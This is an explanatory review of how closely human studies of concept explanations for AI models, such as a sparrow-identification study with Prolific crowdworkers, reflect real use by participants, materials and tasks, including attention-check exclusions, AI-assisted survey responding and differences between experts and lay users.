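# How well human studies of concept explanations reflect real use: participants, domains and tasks

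## Concept explanations, how people are tested on them, and what ecological validity means

A concept explanation accounts for an AI model's output by naming attributes that people recognise and that the model detected or relied on. For a photograph of a bird, the attributes might be "striped chest" and "white throat". For a photograph of skin, one might be "plaque", the dermatological term for a raised, flat-topped patch. These explanations are meant to help people tell correct answers from mistaken ones by showing what each answer is based on. Researchers test this by asking people to make decisions while they can see the explanations.

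*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test. Participants recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, looked at ten photographs of sparrows. Each bird was either a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Next to each photograph were the AI's answer and six boxes with labels such as "striped chest" and "crested head", blue where the model detected the attribute and grey where it didn't. Participants picked a species, rated their confidence and went on to the next bird without learning whether they were right. The study offered the five most accurate people in each group a £5 bonus on top of the usual payment.

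Suppose people name more sparrows correctly with the boxes than without them. A dermatology clinic considering a system of the same design for skin lesions would want to know whether its doctors would gain as much. Some of the benefit might carry over, since doctors also have limited attention and a short row of labelled boxes is easy for anyone to read. But a dermatologist has seen many plaques, while the participant has probably never looked closely at a Savannah sparrow. The doctor can also ask the patient how long the patch has been there. And a participant who misnames a sparrow loses at most a chance at £5. We can't tell from these differences alone whether the benefit to doctors would be smaller, larger or the same.

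### How concept explanations work

The sparrow study used a concept bottleneck model, or CBM. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) took up an older idea and showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into a CBM. A CBM computes its answer in two steps. A network g takes the input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a list of concept values, c = g(x). A function f then computes the answer from that list alone, y = f(c).

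In the bird model that Koh and colleagues built, c has 112 entries for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and y is one of the 200 species in CUB, the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset of photographs with annotated visual attributes. Their other model grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical features, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Bogani and colleagues cut the list to six concepts to avoid overloading their participants.

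Since f computes the answer from c alone, a user can change the answer by changing c, which is called an intervention. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" is really a flaw in the image, she switches that entry off, which turns c into c̃, and the model recomputes the answer as ỹ = f(c̃). In the sparrow study, f is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each concept and converts the total into a probability for one species. Switching "striped chest" from 0 to 1 changes the total by that concept's weight, and the answer flips only if the total crosses the threshold. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a number inside the model and does not show what would happen if somebody could alter the knee or the bird.

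They also reported that interventions raise accuracy substantially, but they tested this with a simulated user rather than radiologists or birdwatchers. They replaced some of the model's wrong concept values with the correct annotations, so the simulated user never misjudged a concept. A Prolific participant judging a sparrow's eyebrow may well get it wrong, which is partly why studies with people are needed.

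Other concept explanations come from networks not designed around concepts. Been Kim and colleagues published one such method in 2018, which uses concept activation vectors. A researcher feeds a trained network some images that show a concept and some that don't, records the activations in one hidden layer, and fits a linear boundary between the two sets. The vector v points across that boundary towards the concept. If h(a) is the network's score for a class, given activations a, then the slope ∇h(a)·v measures how much the score rises or falls with a small step in the direction of the concept.

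The user of such an explanation learns something about an ordinary network but has no concept values to edit. The method also depends on the network having learned the concept in training. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to read bird attributes from a standard network, the probes were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with roughly 3% for the CBMs.

Prototype explanations use images instead of words. A prototype model compares parts of the new image with parts of training images and shows the user the closest matches, such as a training photograph of a bird with a similar head. The user has to work out whether colour, shape or texture makes the two alike. This is a different task from reading "striped chest" and checking whether the chest has stripes, so a finding about one format may not hold for the other.

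### Brunswik's term and what became of it

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked in Vienna and then at Berkeley, once used "ecological validity" to mean the correlation between a cue that people perceive and the property of the world it indicates. *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) cites correlations of about .10 or .15 between height and intelligence, so height is a cue to intelligence with low ecological validity. The correlation describes the environment and doesn't depend on whether anyone judges intelligence by height. A concept in a CBM is a cue in this sense. "Striped chest" is worth showing to people to the extent that stripes go with one of the species.

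Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for his advice on running experiments. He complained that psychologists chose their sample of people carefully but gave little thought to the sample of things those people judged. One researcher had 63 judges estimate intelligence from photographs of 12 children. Another argued that appearances are no guide to intelligence, citing a newspaper story in which a crowd failed to tell a railroad president from a criminal. The crowd had only two people to judge. Results like these may hold for other judges, but they give little reason to expect the same with other faces.

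So he asked for two margins of error, one for a new group of judges and one for a new set of objects. In his own study of 25 judges and 46 photographs, he measured how much ratings of one trait influenced ratings of another. The standard error was .04 calculated over judges and .09 calculated over photographs (for slightly different versions of the correlation). He suspected that sampling situations might matter more than sampling people, because people resemble one another more than situations do.

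In Brunswik's demonstration, a recorder accompanied a university student and interrupted her at random moments in her day. Each time, she estimated the size of whatever she was looking at, and the recorder then measured it. Of the 174 situations, Brunswik analysed the 93 in which the object was at right angles to her line of sight. The largest object was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and on a logarithmic scale her estimates correlated with the measurements at about .99. He could therefore conclude that her perception of size remained accurate across the situations of her day, which a laboratory test with a set of rods could not have shown. He studied only one student, although the recorder's own estimates gave much the same result, and he admitted that the work took "an almost inordinate amount" of time.

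The same complaint applies to many studies of concept explanations. The sparrow experiment had 342 people in its final sample and a pool of 20 photographs, which Bogani and colleagues picked so that all six concepts were clearly visible. This was reasonable, because a box reading "striped chest" confuses people if the bird has its back to the camera. But clinics get images every day in which the relevant features are just as hard to see.

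Medical researchers have recently returned to Brunswik's advice. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* applies it to the short case descriptions that researchers use to test how well lay people judge the urgency of symptoms. Cases drawn from real situations keep the link between greater age and greater risk. If researchers instead write cases by varying age and symptoms independently, that link disappears, and people may decide differently from how they would in life.

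Ecological validity is now used more loosely, to mean how closely the people, materials, task and setting of a study resemble those that its conclusions are about. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, was scathing about this change. He wrote that the term already had a meaning, and that its new users had confused it with representative design, which most of them had never studied. He called the "real world" an absurd concept because it names no particular set of conditions that anyone could sample. He held that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances their study sampled, and so must specify those circumstances. He also found it ironic that psychologists who had dismissed Brunswik's method were now demanding something like it under the wrong name.

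Not everyone objects to the later sense. Kihlstrom's *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* (2021) credits it to the psychologist Martin Orne and defends both senses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. This argument has some force for concept explanations. If stripes separate the two species better in 20 chosen photographs than in a field, the "striped chest" box will help participants more than it would help a birdwatcher. But the argument doesn't obviously apply to differences in stakes or session length, since neither is a cue to anything.

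Researchers have continued to criticize the term "ecological validity". Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, found that psychologists apply it to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and even theories, and seldom define it. They recommend that researchers name the particular context they care about instead of calling for more ecological validity in general. Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, reviewed 118 engineering papers with the term in the title or abstract. In 44 of them, the body of the paper never used the term, and another 37 used it without defining it.

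Pinson and colleagues would drop the term "ecological validity". They prefer "mundane realism" for the resemblance between a study and everyday conditions, and "external validity" for whether its results hold elsewhere. Making a study's method more realistic doesn't guarantee that its results will generalise better. To prove that they do, researchers have to compare the results with data from the real setting, which they often don't have.

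People still use the term despite all this, and it does little harm as long as they say what the study is supposed to resemble. The sparrow experiment, for example, has low ecological validity for a dermatology clinic but might have fairly high validity for a birdwatching app.

### Three neighbouring kinds of validity

Internal validity is how confidently a difference between groups can be attributed to what the researchers varied. The sparrow study has strong internal validity because participants were randomly assigned to work unaided, see only the AI's answer, see the answer with the concepts, or edit the concepts. A difference in accuracy between two groups is therefore likely to come from the support they had. Making a study more realistic does not improve its internal validity. Furby and colleagues (2025) tested a CBM on realistic images with people who knew dermatology, but, as Bogani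 and colleagues point out, they had no group that worked unaided or saw only the AI's answer, so their study can't show what the concepts themselves contributed.

External validity concerns whether a result holds for other people, places and materials. Resemblance to real use is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A trial with real doctors and patients in one clinic may be very lifelike, yet its result may not repeat in a second clinic with different cameras and a different mix of patients. An effect first seen in crowdworkers (people paid per task through an online platform) would have external validity if it also appeared among dermatologists, even if the first study was highly artificial.

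Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Trust ratings, for example, can be a poor measure of how much an explanation helps people. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants judged the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI. They gave higher trust ratings to explanations that listed the ingredients, but caught more of the AI's errors with explanations that showed similar meals.

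### What each level of evaluation was meant to license

Researchers who study explanations in machine learning mostly discuss how closely evaluations resemble real use in terms taken from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The paper divides evaluations into three levels according to who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with domain experts doing the task it was made for, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count experts doing a shortened or partial version of the task, which would include dermatologists judging photographs with no patient present. They want researchers to use explanations written by people as a baseline for comparison. Success is strong evidence that the explanation works in that application, because the study directly tests what the system is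 meant to do.

Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. It costs less and can draw on many more participants. Researchers may ask people which of two explanations is better, have them predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or ask what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim meant this level for general questions about explanations, such as which kinds people understand best under severe time pressure, and not for certifying a product for use on a hospital ward.

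Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses, and scores models on it. This is reasonable when earlier experiments with people have validated the type of model, when a method is immature, or when a human study would be unethical. The simulated interventions of Koh and colleagues are an example.

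The sparrow study doesn't fit neatly into any one level. Its participants were lay people, which makes it human-grounded, but they made the decision itself for each bird rather than predicting the model's output. Buçinca and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They call a task "actual" if the intended users do what the system is intended for, whether or not those users are experts, and contrast it with proxy tasks, in which participants predict the AI's output. On that reading, who the participants are and what they do are separate matters, so a study can be realistic in one and artificial in the other.

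A simplified task supports conclusions about the real one if it keeps the "essence" of that task, meaning whatever makes an explanation useful there. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed identifying what that is as an open problem. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, which could be analysed statistically to find on which tasks the methods perform similarly. They conceded that filling the table would be expensive, because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application. In the meantime, they offered guesses about what matters, including how much time a user can spend on an explanation and how experienced the user is with the task.

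Researchers have mostly run the cheaper, less realistic kinds of study. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) examined 22 studies of people's reliance on AI, and 20 of them used lay people or crowdworkers. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and about a third simulated the AI instead of using a real one. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of participants who decided on college admissions without ever having had such a job. It suggests that this could distort results because people with no stake or interest in a task put less effort into it.

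### Where a study and real use can differ

A study using sparrow photographs differs from clinical use in its participants, materials and tasks. Participants may differ from doctors in what they know about the subject and how readily they can tell that a concept is wrong. The materials may be clearer than those at work, or may include rare, dangerous cases far more often than a doctor sees them. Participants may have to choose between two labels or predict the model's output, while a doctor has to decide on a diagnosis and a treatment.

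The AI may be real or staged, and the researchers may have fixed its error rate in advance. Looking at ten photographs takes a small part of an afternoon, while a doctor might use the same system for years, find out from lab results which diagnoses were wrong, and gradually learn where the system fails. The doctor also answers to a patient and to colleagues. The number of participants doesn't affect how closely a study resembles the clinic, but a study that resembles it in every way could still include too few doctors to tell a useful explanation from a useless one.

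## Crowdworkers as participants

Most papers that propose a way to explain AI never test it on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, such as "user feedback" or "human experiment". The team checked those by hand, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included a human study of some kind, which is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

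The true share is probably higher. The search terms didn't include "user study", a common name for this kind of test, so the search must have missed some papers with human studies. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would only raise the figure to 7%. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five included a test with users, so the rate depends a lot on which papers are surveyed. By either figure, most methods are published without anyone having tried to use the explanations.

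Human studies often describe their participants vaguely. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't give the number of participants. Many left out participants' expertise, education or workplace, or whether the participants knew the authors. Many used college students to test tools meant for people such as pilots and doctors. Several of the papers that did use experts had only two or three of them.

Researchers who want a larger sample of people they don't know can hire crowdworkers. In *HIVE*, a set of experiments on explanations of image classifiers, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) say that most human studies in their field use Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where anyone can post small paid tasks. They recruited 950 participants there, who on average rated their experience with machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

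### From the platform to the final sample

The researcher's first choice, the platform, can matter more than any later one. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk, with about 50 people on each and the same entry requirements. On MTurk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This may mean that some MTurk participants were working together or running several accounts.

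Researchers also screen crowdworkers by approval rate, the share of a person's past tasks that the people who paid for them accepted. Bogani and colleagues required more than 98% for both their sparrow experiment and a companion study in which people sorted legitimate emails from fraudulent ones. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), which tested explanations of chess moves on MTurk, required 95% and at least 100 completed tasks. This filter keeps out people with a record of careless work, but it also favours regulars, who have seen many studies and know what researchers check for. It can also fail badly, as it did in Xu and Malkin's MTurk sample, where everyone had an approval rate above 98%.

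Researchers usually restrict country and language as well. Bogani and colleagues recruited only native English speakers from the UK. This makes sense when the explanation is a row of English words, because nobody can use a box marked "crested head" without knowing what a crest is. But the result may not hold for people who read the labels in a second language, as many doctors do at work. Recruiting from one country also doesn't make the sample representative of that country. Shymanski and colleagues accepted any US resident who met their other conditions, and about 98% of their participants were white and most had a degree.

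Subject knowledge is harder to filter for. Shymanski and colleagues asked for people who knew the basic rules of chess and had them describe themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts. They found no sign that these descriptions matched how well people did on the puzzles. A study that asked crowdworkers how much they know about birds might have the same problem.

Pay affects who signs up and how hard they try. Bogani and colleagues paid £1.30, and Kim and colleagues paid $12 an hour. A flat fee rewards finishing quickly, so researchers often add a bonus for good answers. In their pilot, Shymanski and colleagues paid extra for each test puzzle solved without an error. This gave workers little reason to be careful with the rest of a puzzle once they had made a mistake, so the researchers switched to deducting 20% of the bonus for each mistake.

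Many studies then quiz people on the instructions. Xu and Malkin asked one multiple-choice question about a paragraph in their survey, and even among the participants they didn't suspect of using AI, 9% got it wrong. They let everyone continue, but many researchers would have excluded the people who answered wrongly. Everyone left in the sample would then understand how the system works, but a hospital can't count on all its staff understanding it.

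The last filter is the attention check, a question that tells participants which answer to choose, such as "disagree". Bogani and colleagues used two and excluded anyone who failed either one or who left the browser tab more than three times.

### The people the bird study lost

These rules removed 38 of 401 people (9%) from the email study and 209 of 551 (38%) from the bird study. In the bird study, 196 of the 209 had failed an attention check, and they were very unevenly spread over the four groups. Bogani and colleagues report how many people failed in each group and how many they kept, which is enough to work out approximate failure rates:

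| Group | Failed a check | Kept | Approximate failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support (no AI help) | 130 | 85 | 60% |
| Label only (the AI's answer) | 38 | 85 | 31% |
| Answer with concepts | 19 | 86 | 18% |
| Answer with editable concepts | 9 | 86 | 9% |

Each rate is the number who failed divided by the number who failed plus the number kept (130/215 for the no-support group). The rates leave out the 13 people excluded only for switching tabs, whose groups are unknown. Adding all 13 to any one group would lower that group's rate by less than four percentage points.

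Exclusion rates as different as 60% and 9% could bias the comparison between groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they stay alike only if the exclusions remove the same kinds of people from each. Suppose that 40% of participants are careful and name 80% of the sparrows correctly, that the other 60% are careless and name 65% correctly, and that the AI doesn't affect anyone's accuracy. Without exclusions, both groups would average 71%. If the checks remove all the careless people from the no-support group, those who remain average 80%. If the checks remove only a tenth of the group with editable concepts, all of them careless, the rest average about 72%. The AI would then seem to lower accuracy by about eight points, even though it had no effect.

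Unequal loss of this kind can make the AI look less helpful than it is. Participants in the study were about ten points more accurate with editable concepts than with no support, so the real benefit might be larger. But if the people who skipped the text were the ones looking hardest at the photographs, the no-support group lost the people best at identifying birds, and the study overstates the benefit. We can't tell from the failure rates which way the bias runs.

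Bogani and colleagues offer two explanations. Some participants may have lost interest because they didn't know the birds. Others, in the no-support group, saw no AI text on their screens and may have missed the instruction inside the check because they weren't used to reading text. The second explanation fits the results fairly well, since the more people had to read and do on screen, the fewer failed. It would also explain why so few people failed in the email study, where every group had to read text. If so, the checks excluded many people who were looking at the birds as instructed. That is less worrying than if they had been clicking at random, but people who noticed the check may still differ from those who didn't.

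The high failure rate also led Bogani and colleagues to change how they assigned people to groups. They assigned the first 400 at random, then sent the remaining 151 to particular groups until each had at least 85 usable participants. Assigning everyone at random would have required roughly 860 people, because only about 40% of the no-support group passed. The results didn't change when they repeated the analysis with only the first 400.

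This addresses the concern that later recruits differed from earlier ones, but not the concern about unequal loss, because the checks had already reduced the no-support group among the first 400. Comparing everyone by their original group, including those who failed the checks, would show how much the exclusions matter. A future study could avoid the problem by running its checks before assigning groups, so that group assignment couldn't affect who passes.

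### Participants who use AI

Attention checks catch people who click without reading, but a language model passes them easily. Xu and Malkin therefore recorded what their participants copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied survey text out and pasted at least ten words of other text in, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. In the summer of 2025, this flagged 8% of participants on Prolific (four of 50) and 83.7% on MTurk. Xu and Malkin had no confirmed cases to test their method against, and the Prolific sample was small, but a few wrong flags are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

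They also tried to discourage AI use. They detected none among 50 Prolific participants whom they asked not to use it. On MTurk, they disabled copying and pasting, but estimated that at least 27.5% of people may have used AI anyway. Another 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Prolific has this problem too. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) saw 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copy or paste on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons. In the main study, which blocked pasting and added bot checks, 4.7% tried.

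Only 67% of the participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged answered the comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Yet three commercial chatbots got it right when the researchers tried them. Xu and Malkin suspect that the flagged participants had AI write their open answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. This matters for studies of concept explanations because their participants respond mostly by clicking.

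It's less clear how many "participants" are programs that complete a whole study on their own. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automated respondents at rates of 11–16% on MTurk and 1% or less everywhere else. Most of the automated respondents behaved more like old-fashioned scripts than like language models. A much bigger problem was that the quality of human respondents varied between kinds of platform. However, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reported that Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and hasn't let outsiders examine the detection tool.

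Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, report less reassuring results. Between 6% and 41% of respondents, depending on the platform, failed their tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Part of that difference may be because people pay less attention at home than in front of a researcher. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran freely available agents on their own computer for the price of the electricity, and warn that current prevalence is a poor guide to the future. They found that free text separated agents from people far better than timing or ratings did. The sparrow study relied on choices and ratings, so it had little of the free text most likely to reveal an agent.

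This is less of a concern for older studies. Kim and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT existed, although careless and fraudulent workers were a problem on MTurk long before then.

When a model can solve the task, participants' use of AI changes what the study compares. Someone in the no-support group could photograph the screen, ask a chatbot to name the sparrow and copy the answer. The study would then be comparing one AI with another instead of comparing AI support with unaided work. People in this group also have the most to gain from using a chatbot, because everyone else already has an AI's answer. If many did, the concepts would look less useful than they are.

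AI agents that complete the study without a person could distort it in the opposite direction. A program that reads the words on the page can use "striped chest" directly, so it might benefit from the boxes more than a person would. Rilla and colleagues warn that AI may respond differently to different experimental conditions, in which case a difference between groups would be partly due to the AI's behavior.

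Bogani and colleagues' limit on tab switching gives some protection, since looking up ten birds in another tab would normally exceed it, but it can't detect lookups on a phone. Xu and Malkin found that tab switching is a weak signal of AI use, because many people switch for other reasons and some who use AI hardly switch.

Supervising participants would make AI use less likely. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, rates supervised or identity-checked studies as lower risk than text-heavy online tasks. It also raises the question of when AI help should count as part of how people normally respond. Someone who gets a suspicious email at home can paste it into a chatbot, so a no-support group that obeys a ban on AI may be less realistic than one that breaks it. Yet if researchers allow chatbots, they can no longer tell what people would have done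 alone. They could instead make a general chatbot one of the assigned conditions and measure its effect.

### The case for crowdworkers

Crowdworkers are cheap and quick to recruit. One of the HIVE experiments cost $70 for 50 people working about seven minutes each, or just under six hours in total. At such prices, Kim and colleagues could run 19 studies and compare four explanation methods, which would be very hard to do with radiologists. They point out that most of the burden is the time and skill needed to design the study and build its interface. Poor data also reduces the savings. Gordon and colleagues found that companies with their own panels of participants charged more but were cheapest per usable response, though Prolific, which sponsored the research, is such a company.

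Crowdworkers also have the advantage of not knowing what the researchers hope to find. A colleague from the same laboratory may know which of two explanations the author invented and feel some pressure to like it, so Suh and colleagues worry about undisclosed ties between participants and authors. They also cite evidence that experts who helped build a system, who aren't neutral either, can greatly overestimate how well they understand it. In the sparrow study, each participant saw only one version of the screen and had no connection with the people who made it. Participants could still guess that the researchers wanted them to use the boxes, but not what they were being compared with.

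Online samples can also be more varied than in-person ones. Gordon told Retraction Watch that going back to in-person studies alone would be "extremely regressive", because their participants are usually less diverse. He has an interest in defending his employer, but his point is reasonable when the alternative is a sample of undergraduates. The bird study's participants were 38 years old on average, with a fairly wide spread of ages.

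Some systems are meant for the general public. Anyone with an inbox might use a tool that explains why an email looks fraudulent, so Prolific participants are suitable test users for it, as they are for an app that helps beginners identify birds. But excluding participants who skip instructions needs more thought in these cases, because such people also get fraudulent emails and may need the most help with them. A study that excludes them measures the benefit only to careful readers.

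The case for crowdworkers is weaker when a good judgement depends on knowing the subject. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, asked 100 people to rate descriptions of what the parts of a bird-classifying network respond to. One method tended to produce labels such as "bird", which applies to every photograph and doesn't help tell species apart. Participants rated its descriptions as much less relevant than those from the researchers' own, more specific method (2.59 against 4.30 out of 5), but almost equally precise (3.22 against 3.27). La Rosa and Gilpin think that people without expertise find it hard to mark down a label that is plainly correct. Although Kim and colleagues used crowdworkers successfully, they say that an ideal evaluation would use domain experts or a system's intended users, and give the example of bird experts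 choosing between explanation methods.

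## What changes when participants know the subject

Knowing the subject can make a concept explanation more or less useful. A dermatologist probably makes fewer mistakes on her own than a crowdworker, so the AI has less to correct. But she can also check the explanation, because she knows what a plaque is, can see whether a patch is one, and has her own opinion about how much a plaque matters.

### Birders and beginners with the same AI

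The cleanest way to study expertise is to give experts and non-experts the same task and the same AI. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) did this with bird identification in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*. They recruited 136 people through birding and conservation groups and through Prolific, where they looked for people who worked with nature or animals. A clustering program used scores from a short identification test to sort the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

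Participants then named the species in twelve photographs from CUB, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer with an explanation. Some read a sentence describing features of the bird, such as a yellow belly and a grey head. Others saw the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data. The sentences named attributes, as concept explanations do, but a text-generating model wrote them, with no guarantee that the AI had relied on those attributes. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about exactly half of them.

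With the sentences, experts improved from 48% to 57% and non-experts from 6% to 46%. With the photographs, experts improved from 46% to 55% and non-experts from 8% to 43%. The non-experts gained about four times as much, but mostly because they started so much lower. Anyone who copied every AI answer would have scored 50%, slightly more than the non-experts did. Experts using the AI did better than either the experts or the AI alone.

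It helps to split the gain in accuracy into two parts. Let b be the share of cases that people get right without help, r the share of their mistakes that the AI support corrects, and h the share of their right answers that it spoils. Then:

gain = (1 − b) × r − b × h

The same support can help one group and slightly harm another, even if both respond to it in the same way. Suppose r = 40% and h = 5% for everyone. People who are right half the time alone gain 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 percentage points, while people who are right 90% of the time alone lose half a point (0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 5 = −0.5).

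r and h also depend on what people know. Morrison and colleagues found that experts were better than non-experts at keeping a correct first answer when the AI disagreed with it. But experts kept their correct answer only 29% of the time when all three similar photographs showed the species the AI had wrongly named, compared with 57% when most showed a different species. Three matching pictures presumably made the wrong answer look well supported. The sentences had no significant effect of this kind.

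Everyone in this experiment who saw the AI's answer also saw an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the gains came from each. The experts may have used the answer as a second opinion and got little from the explanation. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* suggests that because domain experts can often decide from the raw data, they rely less on explanations of single outputs and care more about how a model works overall. Lay people may also need less help when a task is familiar. In the email study by Bogani and colleagues, participants who saw concepts were 83% accurate and those who saw only the AI's answer were 81% accurate, not a significant difference.

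### Checking a concept and judging whether it matters

A concept explanation should let people catch the AI's mistakes, but they have to know enough about the subject to notice them. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. The interviews, which lasted about an hour each, show how much users' knowledge varies. Kim had also led the HIVE experiments with crowdworkers, but this time the team chose participants for their range of knowledge. Seven knew little about birds, six a moderate amount and seven a lot. The team also sorted participants into three levels of knowledge about AI.

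Merlin didn't explain its answers, so Kim and colleagues mocked up four kinds of explanation for three real identifications. One identification was correct, one was a mistake an experienced birder might make, and one was a mistake a person wouldn't make. The explanations were heatmaps of the important parts of the photograph, similar training photographs, lists of concepts with numerical weights, and prototypes (matched parts of photographs).

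In the second example, the app misidentified a marsh wren as a house wren. An experienced birder noticed that the heatmap didn't highlight the parts of the bird that tell wrens apart, such as the marsh wren's white eyebrow. A beginner can confirm that a bird has a listed feature, such as a long beak, but may not know that the explanation leaves out a feature needed to identify the bird.

*Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a second paper from the same interviews, examines whether people trusted the app. Three of those who knew little about birds had no good way to judge its answers. One thought it had been perfect so far but added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes." More knowledgeable users were suspicious when the app named a species that was rare in their area, or one of the small brown birds that even specialists confuse. Four people, none of them beginners, rejected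 answers they couldn't confirm for themselves.

Knowledge of AI can raise the same doubts as knowledge of the subject, but for different reasons. Kim and colleagues asked participants whether they would recommend Merlin to a vet who couldn't identify a sick bird. An experienced birder pointed out that sick birds are often young and therefore harder to identify. Someone with a lot of AI knowledge and moderate bird knowledge suspected that the training data contained few sick birds. A study that records only whether its participants are "experts" would miss this difference.

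These were interviews, so they show what people noticed and expected to do, not whether the explanations made them more accurate. Experiments have had similar results, though. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) studied how people judge a program that reads handwritten digits. People struggled to spot its mistakes when the numerals came from an unfamiliar script, and showing them similar examples didn't solve the problem.

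Experts and beginners differ in more than knowledge. Birders who join a study through a birding forum may also be keener or more patient than other participants. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the relevant knowledge to some participants at random. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which non-experts made investment decisions with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who were also told why each factor mattered reported less trust in the assistant. This is better evidence that knowledge itself changes how people see an AI, but reading a few lines about investing is very different from having years of practice.

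### The words on the labels

Merlin's users liked the concept explanations overall, because birders also identify birds by their parts. But four users, all with moderate or high knowledge of birds, found labels such as "long beak" and "white body" too general. One suggested more specific words, such as "rump" and "wingbars". Four people found the format overwhelming, partly because of the numerical weights, and three of these knew little about AI. The groups are tiny, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, with only one person in the smallest.

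A label that is easy for lay people can be too vague for experts. Bogani and colleagues renamed some concepts in their datasets to make them less ambiguous to participants, who saw phrases such as "warm-colored eyebrow". This was sensible for people who had never studied sparrows, but a birder would call the stripe above the eye a supercilium, and might want to know its exact colour and how far back it runs. In dermatology, "plaque" is a precise and familiar word to a doctor, but a lay participant might have to learn it during the instructions, and some would get it wrong.

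Tone might matter as well as vocabulary. Morrison and colleagues cite Calisto and colleagues (2023), who gave explanations of mammogram results to radiologists with different amounts of experience and concluded that how assertive the wording should be depends on the reader's expertise. Morrison and colleagues also varied the assertiveness of explanations about birds, adding words like "definitely" or "might be", and found no effect on how people used the AI's advice.

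Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, asked experienced birders to compare explanations. Their method, CoReX, finds the concepts that an image classifier relies on and learns rules about how they are arranged, such as a teapot's spout being to the right of its handle. For the evaluation, they used sparrows and blackbirds from CUB and consulted three bird specialists while preparing the materials. Four other people, three trained or practised in identifying birds and one a professional bird photographer, then ranked the explanations by usefulness.

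The options were a heatmap, a verbal rule, the two combined, and an official description of the species. The combined explanation and the official description did better than the heatmap or the rule alone. The official description's success is a slight problem for the method, because that description contains nothing about what the classifier relied on. The birders may have been judging how well the options described birds more than how well they explained the AI.

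The experts also didn't always agree. Finzel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds. Experts in the same subject can evidently want different things from an explanation, so a study with one or two of them might pick up a personal preference. The study had no lay group for comparison. Nobody used the explanations to identify a bird, so we can't tell from the rankings whether the preferred format improves decisions.

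### Doctors and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested CBMs with both medical specialists and lay people. The 12 specialists were doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. For each of ten photographs, they decided whether the patient had malignant melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's answer and its values for 22 concepts, and could change any value with a slider. Half also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image behind the model's concept values.

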